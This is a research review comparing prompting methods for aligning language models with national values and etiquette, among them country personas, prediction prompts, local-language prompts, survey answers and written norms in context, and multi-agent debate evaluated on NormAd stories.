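Testing on held-out countries shows that the wording was not simply fitted to the countries used for tuning. However, tuning and testing used the same ten questions, so an instruction could improve the model's answers to those questions without making it any better at describing a country's values, let alone its workplace etiquette. The gains were also mainly for countries far from the default. With tuned prompts, the larger of OpenAI's two open models moved 4.29 closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States.

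### Three ways to mention a country

Tao and colleagues asked the model to be a person from the country. That is only one of the ways a country can enter a conversation, and users more often mention where they themselves are from. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared these approaches on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic for Egypt, Spanish for Mexico and Hindi for India. Each model answered under four conditions:

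- **Language only:** the question in the local language, with no country.
- **User's country:** "I am from Kenya."
- **Persona:** "Answer as if you are from Kenya."
- **Prediction:** "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

The last three were in the local language too, so comparing them with the first isolates the effect of naming the country.

Wedgwood and colleagues measured the gap between each answer and the distribution of human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For most questions this was a Wasserstein distance. Their main score is

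directional alignment = gap of the model's plain English answer − gap of its answer to the new prompt.

A positive score means the prompt brought the answer closer to the survey. The percentages in brackets are coverage, the share of questions that got a usable answer rather than a refusal or hedge.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 (99.7%) | 0.007 (96.7%) | 0.031 (96.9%) | 0.073 (96.7%) |
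| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 (92.5%) | 0.018 (91.6%) | 0.019 (92.7%) | 0.019 (92.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 (85.1%) | 0.038 (80.1%) | 0.059 (86.1%) | 0.075 (79.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 (99.1%) | −0.007 (96.6%) | 0.020 (96.6%) | 0.034 (96.3%) |

Asking for a prediction worked best on every model except Claude, which did about equally well with any prompt that named the country. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, asking for a prediction beat assigning a persona in all 13 combinations. The models evidently contain some information about other countries' opinions that role-play does not fully bring out.

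A prediction prompt cut GPT-5.4's gap from 0.343 to 0.270, or 21 percent, compared with the 35 percent fall in GPT-4o's average map distance that Tao and colleagues found. The two scales differ, however, because Wedgwood and colleagues compare a single answer with a whole population's answers, so their gap cannot reach zero unless everyone in the country agrees. In the hypothetical country described earlier, whose people are split over contradicting a manager, no single answer can bring the gap below about 0.38. Some of the remaining 0.270 therefore comes from disagreement among people, which no prompt could remove as long as the model gives only one answer.

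Refusals complicate the comparison between models. Gemini has the best score in the table, 0.075, but it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions. If questions without a usable answer counted as no gain, Gemini's score would drop to about 0.059 and GPT-5.4's to 0.071. Gemini also refused most often in Arabic, and the Arabic-speaking countries are among those where naming the country helps most.

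The weak result for "I am from Kenya" is harder to call a failure. The question still asks for the model's own view, and there is no obvious reason for a model to change its view of democracy because the user is Kenyan. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should. Advice is different, because the employee who wonders whether to contradict a manager wants an answer that fits the office. A prediction of what Vietnamese people think can inform that advice but doesn't replace it. A developer could ask for the prediction first and then for advice that takes it into account, although none of the four conditions tests this.

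Finland's problem also remains, though it is milder. Great Britain, Canada and the United States were weak cases for every model. GPT-5.4 gained between 0.010 and 0.025 on them with prediction prompts. Qwen got worse on all three. Its answers moved away from the survey on about 40 percent of the usable questions and closer on only a quarter. Jordan was the best case for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, well-known contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries, which fits the earlier results well.

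### Which topics improve

With prediction prompts, the models improved most on questions about religion and science, where GPT-5.4 and Qwen both gained 0.187 and Gemini gained 0.175. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also improved on work and economic fairness, by 0.111 and 0.130 respectively. The largest gains on individual questions were for the importance of God, belief in God, freedom versus security, the environment versus economic growth, and worries about war and terrorism.

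Naming the country did little to improve answers about trust in institutions, the fairness of elections and accountability for corruption, or made them worse. Qwen's scores were slightly negative on democracy and trust. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. It also predicted that people in Argentina and Colombia would be a little more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, when they were less optimistic.

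This pattern casts some doubt on results from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses questions about God, abortion and homosexuality but none about confidence in courts or elections. A method can do well on the map if the model simply gives more religious answers for Jordan than for Sweden.

### Is the local language enough?

Many users never name a country and simply write in Vietnamese or Arabic. Tao and colleagues rejected relying on the prompt's language alone for cultural alignment. They did not test this approach themselves, but cited earlier studies of 14 countries and languages. Besides the familiar problem that several countries can share a language, they pointed out that many people have to write in English at work but would rather not sound American.

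Wedgwood and colleagues' results support them. Switching to the local language without naming the country produced scores between −0.034 and 0.012. The answers changed but did not get consistently closer to those of the people who speak the language.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions in eight languages and ten countries, and they state that matching the prompt's language to the questionnaire's steers models more effectively than existing methods. Their alignment score is 1 minus a normalised Wasserstein distance, so higher is better. These are averages over the eight models for five of the countries:

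| Prompt | China | Germany | Japan | Vietnam | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.8124 | 0.8408 | 0.8417 | 0.8093 | 0.8810 |
| Local language, no country | 0.8365 | 0.8608 | 0.8643 | 0.8370 | 0.8874 |
| English, country named | 0.8357 | 0.8607 | 0.8528 | 0.8145 | 0.8914 |
| Local language, country named | 0.8593 | 0.8771 | 0.8734 | 0.8396 | 0.8943 |
| English, country named, five real survey results added | 0.8601 | 0.8576 | 0.8665 | 0.8328 | 0.8992 |

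The results support a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues make. On its own, the local language roughly tied with naming the country in English for China and Germany, did better for Japan and Vietnam, and did worse for Chile. English prompts with real survey results beat it for three of the five countries. Adding the local language to another method usually helped, in more than 82 percent of 240 cases by Liu and colleagues' count.

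Even so, a gain of 0.02 or more from language alone conflicts with Wedgwood and colleagues' results, most likely because the tasks differ. Wedgwood and colleagues' language-only prompt asks for the one answer that matches the model's own view. Liu and colleagues ask for the percentage of people who would choose each option, and instruct the model to base it on how humans may respond. This is a prediction task even when the prompt names no country, and prediction also worked best for Wedgwood and colleagues. Writing the prompt in German hints at which people's answers to predict, but it is a much weaker cue to German views when the prompt asks for the model's own opinion.

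The choice of countries also matters. Liu and colleagues picked countries where the survey used a single language, and several of those languages, such as Japanese and Vietnamese, are spoken mainly in one country. Gains were smaller in Spanish, which they attribute to the model giving an average opinion across Spanish-speaking countries. Wedgwood and colleagues relied more on widely shared languages, with three countries each for Arabic, Spanish and English.

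Older models also account for some of the difference. In Liu and colleagues' study, the model closest to those Wedgwood and colleagues used is GPT-5. For China, it scored 0.8601 with the language alone and 0.8953 with the country named in English. For Germany, the language alone lowered its score slightly, from 0.8826 to 0.8801, while naming the country raised it to 0.9129. The order was reversed for Japan and Vietnam, but the advantage of language over naming the country shows no clear sign of growing.

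Liu and colleagues report how well each language's answers fit the matching country. If translation made the models spread their percentages more evenly, the fit might improve with many countries at once, and the gain would have little to do with culture. Comparing the models' answers to Vietnamese prompts with German survey answers would show whether this happened.

Two studies compared language and country directly, and in both, naming the country worked better than changing the language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that naming the culture improved the fit more than changing the language, and that doing both was no better than naming it in English. Luther and Brown added up six models' distances from China's Hofstede scores. The total was 1,350 for English prompts and 1,145 for Chinese ones. Naming China reduced it to 948 in English but only to 1,059 in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found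 that combining the two usually helped, so the benefit may depend on whether a model has to pick an answer or estimate percentages. For a developer choosing one measure, naming the country is the safer choice, preferably in a request for a prediction. The local language is worth adding where tests show that it helps.

Better language skills don't reliably give a model a better cultural fit. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English to imagine surveying ten random people, with the language as the only clue to the country. Google's Gemma models with better language skills also matched local opinion better, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent relationship between the two. Building a model for one language doesn't guarantee a better result either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested specialised models for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and with prediction prompts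 none of them beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini in the language it was built for. The Arabic model, Jais, moved away from the survey answers. However, at least two of the three were much smaller than the general models, so this is not a fair test of specialisation.

The language of a request can still change the advice a model gives. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of attitudes to mental health, gave models the same information in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend that a friend see a therapist. Earlier research found a similar difference among people. Adjusting the advice for Chinese prompts might suit someone in Chengdu, but a Chinese speaker in Toronto would get the same adjustment without asking for it.

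## Adding survey answers and written norms to the prompt

A prompt that only names Vietnam relies on what the model already associates with the country. If those associations are wrong or too weak, a developer can add evidence about Vietnamese people to the context window, the text a model can take into account when it answers. This does not always help. A profile built from WVS data had little effect on Microsoft's Phi-4, although in another experiment a detailed country profile worked better than the country's name alone. The effect depends largely on what the evidence is and how closely it relates to the question.

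### Five answers from the same country

Rochelle Choenni and Ekaterina Shutova built *Self-Alignment* on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. They used 237 statements that other researchers had adapted from the WVS. Each has a blank and two possible answers, such as "Religion is _ to me" with "important" or "unimportant". The survey often uses longer scales, so they reduced these to two answers. On a ten-point scale, for example, 1 to 5 became "disagree" and 6 to 10 became "agree". To test a statement, they put five others before it in the same language, each completed with the target country's majority answer.

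One of the prompts for the United States contained these statements about immigration:

| Immigration... | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|
| creates more employment | agree |
| raises crime | disagree |
| causes social conflict | disagree |
| makes the culture more diverse | agree |
| fills vacancies that matter | agree |
| makes terrorism more likely | left blank |

Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, did not reliably match the American majority on terrorism without the five examples. When the prompt included them, its answer was "disagree", which matched the majority. Its explanation was that the earlier answers showed a generally positive view of immigration.

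Choenni and Shutova compared four ways of choosing the examples. They selected statements either at random or by how much their wording overlapped with the test statement, and drew them from either the whole survey or the test statement's category. Choosing similarly worded statements from the whole survey worked best. It improved Llama3-8B's responses to 73 percent of the statements the model had got wrong, left 9 percent unchanged and made 18 percent worse. Shuffling the five examples did not change the 73 percent figure.

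The method also worked in other languages, each paired with one country. These are the percentages of initially misaligned statements that improved:

| Model | English (US) | German (Germany) | Romanian (Romania) | Vietnamese (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 73 | 67 | 76 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 67 | 59 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70 | 72 | 66 | 65 |
| CommandR 35B | 65 | 68 | 70 | 72 |
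| BLOOMz 7B | 51 | 60 | 63 | 59 |

These percentages overstate the method's benefit. Choenni and Shutova asked for ten answers to each statement, called it misaligned if even one was wrong, and added examples only to the misaligned statements. A statement that the model got right nine times out of ten could therefore improve by luck on the second attempt. The 120 statements that Llama3-8B got right every time were not retested with examples, so their results could not get worse. Luck cannot explain the whole improvement, because similar examples worked better than random ones. But a developer who added examples to every request would probably see a smaller net gain.

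### From answers to people

Five majority answers describe a country as if it were one person. Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), in *ValuesRAG*, instead look for survey respondents who resemble the person whose answers they want to predict. Their method is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. It has three steps:

1. A model turns each WVS respondent's answers to 207 value questions into a one-paragraph summary of that person's values. It writes another paragraph about their age, education, religion and other demographics. The collection covers 97,221 people.
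2. For a person from a different survey, the software finds the 100 respondents with the most similar demographic paragraphs. A second program reranks them and keeps the best three.
3. The final prompt combines the person's demographics, the three respondents' summaries and the question. The model reasons about which respondent is the closest match and answers as the person would.

One test case was an unemployed 27-year-old Chinese man with a postgraduate education. The question was whether the number of children people have is a personal matter in which the government should not interfere. The software retrieved records of three Chinese men aged 25 to 29. One was a clerical worker whose summary mentioned personal autonomy and scepticism towards institutions.

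Seo and colleagues tested the method on surveys from Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They counted an answer as correct if it fell in the same half of the scale as the person's real answer. These are average accuracies over the six surveys:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Five example answers | 51.2% | 51.5% |
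| Demographic description | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Description and examples | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| ValuesRAG | 62.0% | 59.8% |

Adding the retrieved summaries to the demographic description improved results, with the largest gain in India. The exception was Latin America with Gemini, where the description alone did slightly better. One summary raised GPT-4o mini's average to 60.8 percent, and ten did no better.

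The accuracy is still low. Random guessing between the two halves would be right 50 percent of the time, and ValuesRAG was right 50.3 percent of the time in Latin America with GPT-4o mini. Seo and colleagues also did not compare ValuesRAG with giving every respondent the most common answer in their country. The results do not show that ValuesRAG beats *Self-Alignment* either, because the comparison used five random example answers, and random examples were the weakest choice in Choenni and Shutova's tests.

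Abels and colleagues also use real respondents, but they try to predict the distribution of answers across a whole country. They draw people from the country's WVS sample and turn each person's answers to the ten Inglehart–Welzel questions into a value persona, a set of short sentences that begin with "You". The model answers a new question once for each persona, and its averaged answer probabilities are the prediction for the country. This requires access to the model's answer scores.

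The wording of the sentences affects the predictions. Given "You oppose homosexuality", a model may predict conservative answers on every topic. Abels and colleagues therefore instructed the model that wrote the descriptions to discourage such generalizations, and predictions were worse without this instruction.

The tests covered 12 models and 35 other WVS questions in ten countries, nine of them at the outer edge of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Value personas predicted average answers more accurately than a country name or a demographic persona for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did badly. Once the prompt contained a person's values, adding their nationality helped only a little. The main drawback is that every persona needs its own request, although a small number of personas produced much of the improvement.

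Even with personas, the simulated populations agreed with each other too much. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature *T*, a setting that flattens the probabilities, but this also drags the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for that with

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k),

where p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is the option's number on the scale and q_k is the new probability. They choose β so that the average answer stays where it was.

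Suppose a model gives options 1 to 4 probabilities of 5, 15, 60 and 20 percent, for an average of 2.95. A temperature of 2 without the correction changes them to about 12, 21, 42 and 24 percent and lowers the average to 2.79. With the correction, they become 9, 18, 43 and 30 percent, which is more spread out than the original but still averages 2.95. The calibrated distributions came much closer to the human ones. But to set *T* for one question, Abels and colleagues needed real answers to the other questions, so the calibration uses more survey data than the personas do.

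### Norms written out as sentences

If the prompt only lists survey answers, the model has to infer what they have in common. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025) instead has a model summarise the answers as written norms beforehand. For each of 13 WVS topics in each of 18 countries, the model receives five survey questions with the country's most common answers. It writes a norm for each question and then a more general norm for the topic. For example, the American norms on religion are based on questions about God, life after death, hell and heaven, and the general norm is that such beliefs shape Americans' values. The prompt for a test question on the same topic then includes these norms.

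The three models tested are small reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Every prompt named the country. The score is 100 for a perfect match with the most common answers and falls as the straight-line distance from them grows.

| Model | Country only | Survey answers as examples | Norms written from the topic alone | Norms written from survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
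| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 60.38 | 61.19 | 61.66 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 62.05 | 64.77 | 65.80 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 67.21 | 66.40 | 68.24 |

Adding raw survey answers to the prompt made two of the three models worse, while adding norms based on survey answers improved all three. Abels and colleagues likewise found that written descriptions worked better than raw answers given as examples. The improvements were small, though, and the smallest model's gain of 0.44 was close to zero.

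Wang and colleagues also tried giving the norm-writing model all the answer options, ranked by popularity. This removed most of the gain, and they attribute the loss to noise. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it gives no credit for knowing any answer except the most common one.

The paper concludes that reasoning models make better use of norms, but the evidence for this is thin. Adding norms raised the 14B reasoning model's score by 2.69 points and a comparable non-reasoning model's score by 2.30, but the non-reasoning model scored higher both with and without norms.

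Survey topics are broad, and a norm about religion in America doesn't help with most requests. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, the norm generator, to write up to three norms for each request. A second model, the responder, answers with those norms in its prompt. In one example, a user asks for advice on sunscreen, and the norms lead the responder to add advice on suitable clothing.

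NORMCRAFT as a whole is not training-free. The responder stays frozen, but Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on 1,290 examples derived from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions. This still requires much less training than building a model for every culture, since the run took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor and the same generator then served 14 different responders.

Zhang and colleagues also tested generators without this training, which shows how much the training contributes. SafeWorld and CultureBank are collections of requests with reference norms or cultural descriptions. Another model judged the answers for coverage and faithfulness. Coverage is the percentage of answers with at least one claim that matches the reference. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's cultural claims that match.

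| Norms in the prompt | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| From an untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| From an untrained generator shown three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
| From the trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

On SafeWorld, putting three examples in the generator's prompt achieved about 90% of the full gain in coverage and 80% of the gain in faithfulness. Two human annotators scored answers to 50 of the requests and rated this untrained version slightly higher than NORMCRAFT, though the sample was too small to tell which was better. A developer who wants a training-free method could reasonably use this version.

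The CultureBank results give more reason for caution, because the untrained generators reduced coverage there. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since an answer scored zero on CultureBank if the generator's output was unusable, while on SafeWorld the responder answered without norms.

SafeWorld coverage rose from 52.4 to 75.4 percent without a second model, when an untrained copy of the responder, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote the norms. Asking the same model to reason in general terms before answering produced only 57.6 percent. The model apparently had a good deal of cultural knowledge that it did not use when asked for practical advice. However, the comparison is not quite fair. For 291 of the 483 requests, the generator's instructions were to identify which norm the described behaviour violates. This revealed that there was a violation to find, a hint that the plain prompt did not contain.

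Norms that do not fit the request can make responses worse. Zhang and colleagues also searched the generator's training norms for the three closest matches and gave those directly to the responder. Coverage fell slightly on SafeWorld and from 81.3 to about 50 percent or lower on CultureBank. The collection had only 2,016 entries, so it probably contained nothing useful for many requests. Generated norms can also be wrong or too sweeping, and the responder has no estimate of how reliable they are. For example, "employees do not contradict managers in meetings" would be bad guidance if the employee in Osaka had spotted a safety fault.

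### Is the model copying?

In the immigration example, the five completed statements almost reveal the answer, so these methods may only let a model copy answers to similar questions. That would severely limit their use, because developers can look up the answers to questions a survey has already asked and need the evidence to help with questions that nobody has asked.

The studies differ a lot in how far they separate the evidence from the test:

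| Method | Evidence | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Alignment* | Five answers from the same survey, chosen for similar wording | One other statement |
| ValuesRAG | Summaries of other people's answers to 207 WVS questions | Six other surveys |
| Value personas | Answers to the ten Inglehart–Welzel questions | 35 other WVS questions |
| Norms from survey answers | Five questions per topic | Other questions on the same topics |
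| NORMCRAFT | Norms written for each request by a generator trained on other norms | Separate benchmarks |

*Self-Alignment* is the most exposed to the objection that the model copies the answers in its prompt. If five answers gave the model a general picture of American values, any five should work about as well, but randomly chosen ones helped least. In rare cases, the model's explanation for agreeing with a statement was that the earlier ones had been agreed with. Choenni and Shutova tested only survey-style statements and acknowledge that the effect on ordinary conversation is unknown.

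*Beyond Demographics* (2024) tested carry-over between topics more directly by giving models one opinion and then asking about other topics. The models' answers became more like those of real people on topics in the same belief network, a group of opinions that tend to go together, but not on topics from a different network. Fine-tuning the models on the opinion produced the same pattern, so the limit does not seem to come from prompting itself.

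The ValuesRAG results suggest that the model is not copying answers from similar questions, but also that the gains are not large. In a separate test, Seo and colleagues gave the model a summary of a person's answers to 207 WVS questions and asked it to predict that person's answers to 52 others. GPT-4o mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent when it had only a demographic description. If copying from similar questions were easy, so many answers should have helped more, although a one-paragraph summary must lose most of the detail. The European survey shares many questions with the WVS, yet in the main test it showed GPT-4o mini's smallest gain over the best alternative prompt, at 0.8 points, compared with 6.7 points in India.

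Some of the questions used to test value personas are closely related to information already in the persona. For example, a persona includes how important God is to the respondent, and the test questions cover the importance of religion, attendance at services and confidence in churches. Other questions, such as those about confidence in the police or whether competition is harmful, are much less related. Personas outperform the country name on most questions, which suggests that some of the benefit extends to these less related ones. Averaging the results for the two groups separately would show how much.

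Wang and colleagues keep the test questions separate from the survey answers they use, but the two cover the same topics. They also tried another benchmark, but only with fine-tuned versions of their models, so the result provides little evidence about norms in a prompt. Their norms written from the topic alone avoid this overlap because they use no survey answers, but these norms raised two of the three scores by less than a point.

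NORMCRAFT separates training and test data most cleanly. Zhang and colleagues split the norms between training and testing before writing any scenarios, and they also used benchmarks from other sources. Similar norms may still appear in both the training and test data. But retrieving the training norms hurt the responder's performance, which suggests that they didn't contain the benchmark answers.

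*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) proposes a stricter way to test survey methods. The prompt contains a respondent's answers to one set of questions, and the test uses a second set that measures different attitudes. Each test question still has at least one related question in the first set, so the design tests whether a model can reason from one attitude to a related one, but not whether answers about religion, for example, help with questions about office manners.

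Direct evidence from people also shows that general values are a poor guide to specific situations. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang et al., 2026) compared the questionnaire answers of more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore with the values they said they would put first in realistic situations, for example within the family. Their questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another but were more consistent between situations on the same topic. For the employee with the difficult manager, a few reliable facts about Vietnamese offices would probably be more useful than a long summary of Vietnamese values.

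## Debate between models, tested on etiquette stories

Etiquette questions test cultural fit more directly than a value survey does, because the answers can often be checked against a written norm. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built one such test, *NormAd*, from the etiquette pages of Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to other countries' customs. It contains 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries, about eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners. For each story, the model must judge whether a character's action was socially acceptable, answering yes, no or neither.

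Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the stories. For each country and type of etiquette, they gave it the country's norms and asked for three stories in which someone follows a norm and three in which someone breaks one. They also asked for three "neither" stories, which used norms from a different region of the Inglehart–Welzel map and to which the accompanying rule does not apply. No story names a country or explains a custom, so the model being tested has to rely on the context in the prompt and on what it already knows.

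That context comes at three levels. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer for Egypt is no.

| Level | Context in the prompt | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | Egyptian guests should leave a little food |
| Country and value | Egypt, plus respect and appreciation for the host's effort | How an Egyptian guest shows appreciation |
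| Rule | Leave a small amount of food to signify abundance and show appreciation | An empty plate breaks this rule |

The value could even mislead a model here, since Michael cleared his plate out of appreciation.

Two graduate students who saw the rules answered 95.6 percent of 480 stories correctly. Students from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6 percent when given the country and value, but on only 12 stories per country. The best models in the original study scored 51 to 56 percent when given only the country, and Rao and colleagues did not test people under that condition.

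The test's design partly explains the low country-only scores. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* that "neither" means the accompanying rule is irrelevant, but the country-only prompt does not show the rule. In one "neither" story, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly, so a model that cannot see the rule has no reason to answer "neither".

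These stories make up 30.5 percent of the corrected release, so a model that got all of them wrong and every other story right would score 69.5 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3 percent when given only the country, but it was right on about 94 percent of the stories whose answer was yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a more serious weakness, recognising only 62.3 percent of the violations compared with 96.5 percent of the acceptable actions.

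### Two debaters and a judge

Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, used NormAd to test whether two small models do better together than alone. A debate has four steps:

1. Each model reads the story and gives an answer with a short explanation.
2. Each reads the other's answer and writes feedback on it.
3. Each reads both answers and both pieces of feedback, then gives a final answer.
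4. If the final answers match, that is the verdict. If they differ, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, reads the whole exchange and decides.

In a variant, each model can choose at step 2 to reflect on its own answer instead of responding to the other's.

Ki and colleagues tested debates between all 21 pairs of seven open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 are mainly English models. EXAONE-3 adds Korean, Yi-1.5 and InternLM-2.5 add Chinese, and Aya-23 and SeaLLM-3 cover many languages.

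Every debate prompt included the specific rule and stated that it was always accurate, so the debaters could judge whether an empty plate breaks a rule about leaving food without knowing what Egyptians do. The experiment tests how well models apply a norm they are given, as they must in the methods that supply norms as text. It provides little evidence about whether two models can pool their cultural knowledge.

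| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model, country only | 48.6% |
| One small model, with the rule | 66.9% |
| One small model, with the rule and one reflection | 68.9% |
| Each debater's final answer | 71.7% |
| Verdict after debate | 76.3% |
| Verdict after debate with optional reflection | 75.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B alone, with the rule | 79.2% |

Supplying the rule raised accuracy by about 18 points, and debate then added roughly half as much. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the debate verdict was more accurate than the better of the two models working alone. The highest accuracy was 80.4 percent, from Gemma-2 and EXAONE-3 with optional reflection.

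Letting models choose between reflecting and giving feedback did not help on average. Yi-1.5 and Aya-23 nearly always reflected, while most of the others usually gave feedback. InternLM-2.5 did badly in this variant, and the accuracy of its own final answers fell to 28.3 percent when it was paired with Gemma-2. Most of that loss did not carry over to the judge's verdicts.

### Where the gain comes from

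Ki and colleagues conclude that debate lets small models match a much larger one, but they used that larger model as the judge. When they replaced the judge with a random choice between the debaters' conflicting answers, average accuracy fell from 76.3 to 71.8 percent. Nearly half of the improvement over a single small model therefore came from a judge that scores 79.2 percent without any debate. They instructed the judge to rely only on the debate, but they also gave it the story and the rule, so it may be answering the question itself.

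That leaves about 5 points to explain, and some of them come from having a second try. A model makes three calls whether it reflects once or takes part in a debate. Reflection added 2 points, so reading another model's views seems to be worth nearly 3 more. However, Ki and colleagues also let Llama-3 and Gemma-2 reflect repeatedly, and the advantage disappeared:

| | Llama-3 | Gemma-2 | Average |
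|---|---|---|---|
| One reflection | 65.7% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| Two reflections | 67.8% | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| Three reflections | 68.9% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Own final answers after debating each other | 66.5% | 76.7% | 71.6% |

Two reflections take about as long as a debate. For this pair, debating helped little more than letting each model reconsider alone, although Gemma-2 did benefit from the exchange. Longer debates did not improve the verdict, which scored 79.7 percent after one round and 79.5 percent after five.

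The paper's figures on changed answers also overstate the benefit of debate. Both debaters were right on 29.5 percent of stories at the start and 63.7 percent at the end, but much of that improvement only made up for an unusually low starting point. The counts imply that a debater's first answer was right about 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for a single model given the same rule. The debate prompt requires an explanation as well as an answer, which may have made the first answers less accurate.

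Before running any debates, Ki and colleagues calculated that accuracy would average 81.9 percent if a perfect selector took the correct answer whenever either model had it. This is the best evidence that a second model contributes something different, and it shows that the models make different mistakes. But models can make different mistakes without having different cultural knowledge, especially when the rule is in the prompt. For example, two models that each erred on a third of the stories, independently of each other, would give the selector an accuracy of about 89 percent.

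Three further controls would help to settle the matter: a debate with only the country named, a debate between two copies of one model, and a majority vote over repeated answers from one model. Researchers have since run the last two on other tasks, mostly mathematics and general knowledge:

- *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gains from debate to majority voting, which on its own raised one small model's average from 72 to 77 percent.
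- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate lost its advantage when the comparison was a vote over nine independent answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average.
- *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate between copies of a model with the same model revising alone. On hard mathematics problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7 percent in debate and 48.3 percent alone.

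There is at least one counter-example, *MADIAVE* (2025), in which GPT-4o agents had to infer unstated attributes of products. With ten calls for each method, debate scored 87.9 percent and majority voting 86.7 percent, so debate can add a little beyond repetition. None of these tests used etiquette stories, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, they support the same conclusion as the controls on NormAd, and the most likely explanation for most of the gain is extra attempts plus a stronger judge.

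### Does debate help all cultures equally?

Ki and colleagues grouped the countries by region of the Inglehart–Welzel map and compared each group with the English-speaking countries, which had the highest accuracy:

parity = accuracy for the group / accuracy for the English-speaking group.

A score of 1 means equal accuracy. These are the five groups that were furthest behind when the prompt named only the country:

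| Group | Country only | With the rule | Rule and reflection | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| Orthodox Europe | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.880 | 0.934 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Latin America | 0.887 | 0.943 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| West and South Asia | 0.894 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Average of all eight groups | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.972 |

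Debate spread accuracy more evenly, but most of the improvement came from the rule. On average, debate scored only 0.003 higher than a single reflection. Some pairs did much better. Gemma-2 with Aya-23 reached 0.994, compared with 0.964 for the judge alone. Some of that lead may be luck, since there were 21 pairs to choose from.

Parity also has to be read alongside accuracy, because the ratio would rise if a method did worse on English-speaking countries, though that did not happen here. One figure in the paper is wrong. Ki and colleagues write that correct final decisions were rarest for the Confucian group, at 19.1 percent, but by their own counts this is the share of stories on which both debaters were wrong. Both were right on 65.9 percent.

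### The cost, and the risk of agreeing on the wrong norm

A debate takes six calls per story, plus a seventh if the judge has to decide. Optional reflection raises the six to eight. These are the average times for the whole set of stories:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| One small model | 32 minutes |
| One small model with reflection | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Debate | 3 hours 12 minutes, plus 28 minutes for the judge |
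| Debate with optional reflection | 4 hours 16 minutes, plus 28 minutes for the judge |
| Gemma-2-27B alone | 1 hour 52 minutes |

The debates also needed two graphics processors, and a third for the judge. A developer who can run the judge would usually do better to ask it directly, since it was faster than a debate and more accurate than the average verdict. Newer models weaken the case for debate further. On the corrected stories, Singh and colleagues found that a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family scored 80.2 percent with the rule in a single call, about the same as the best debate. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8 percent.

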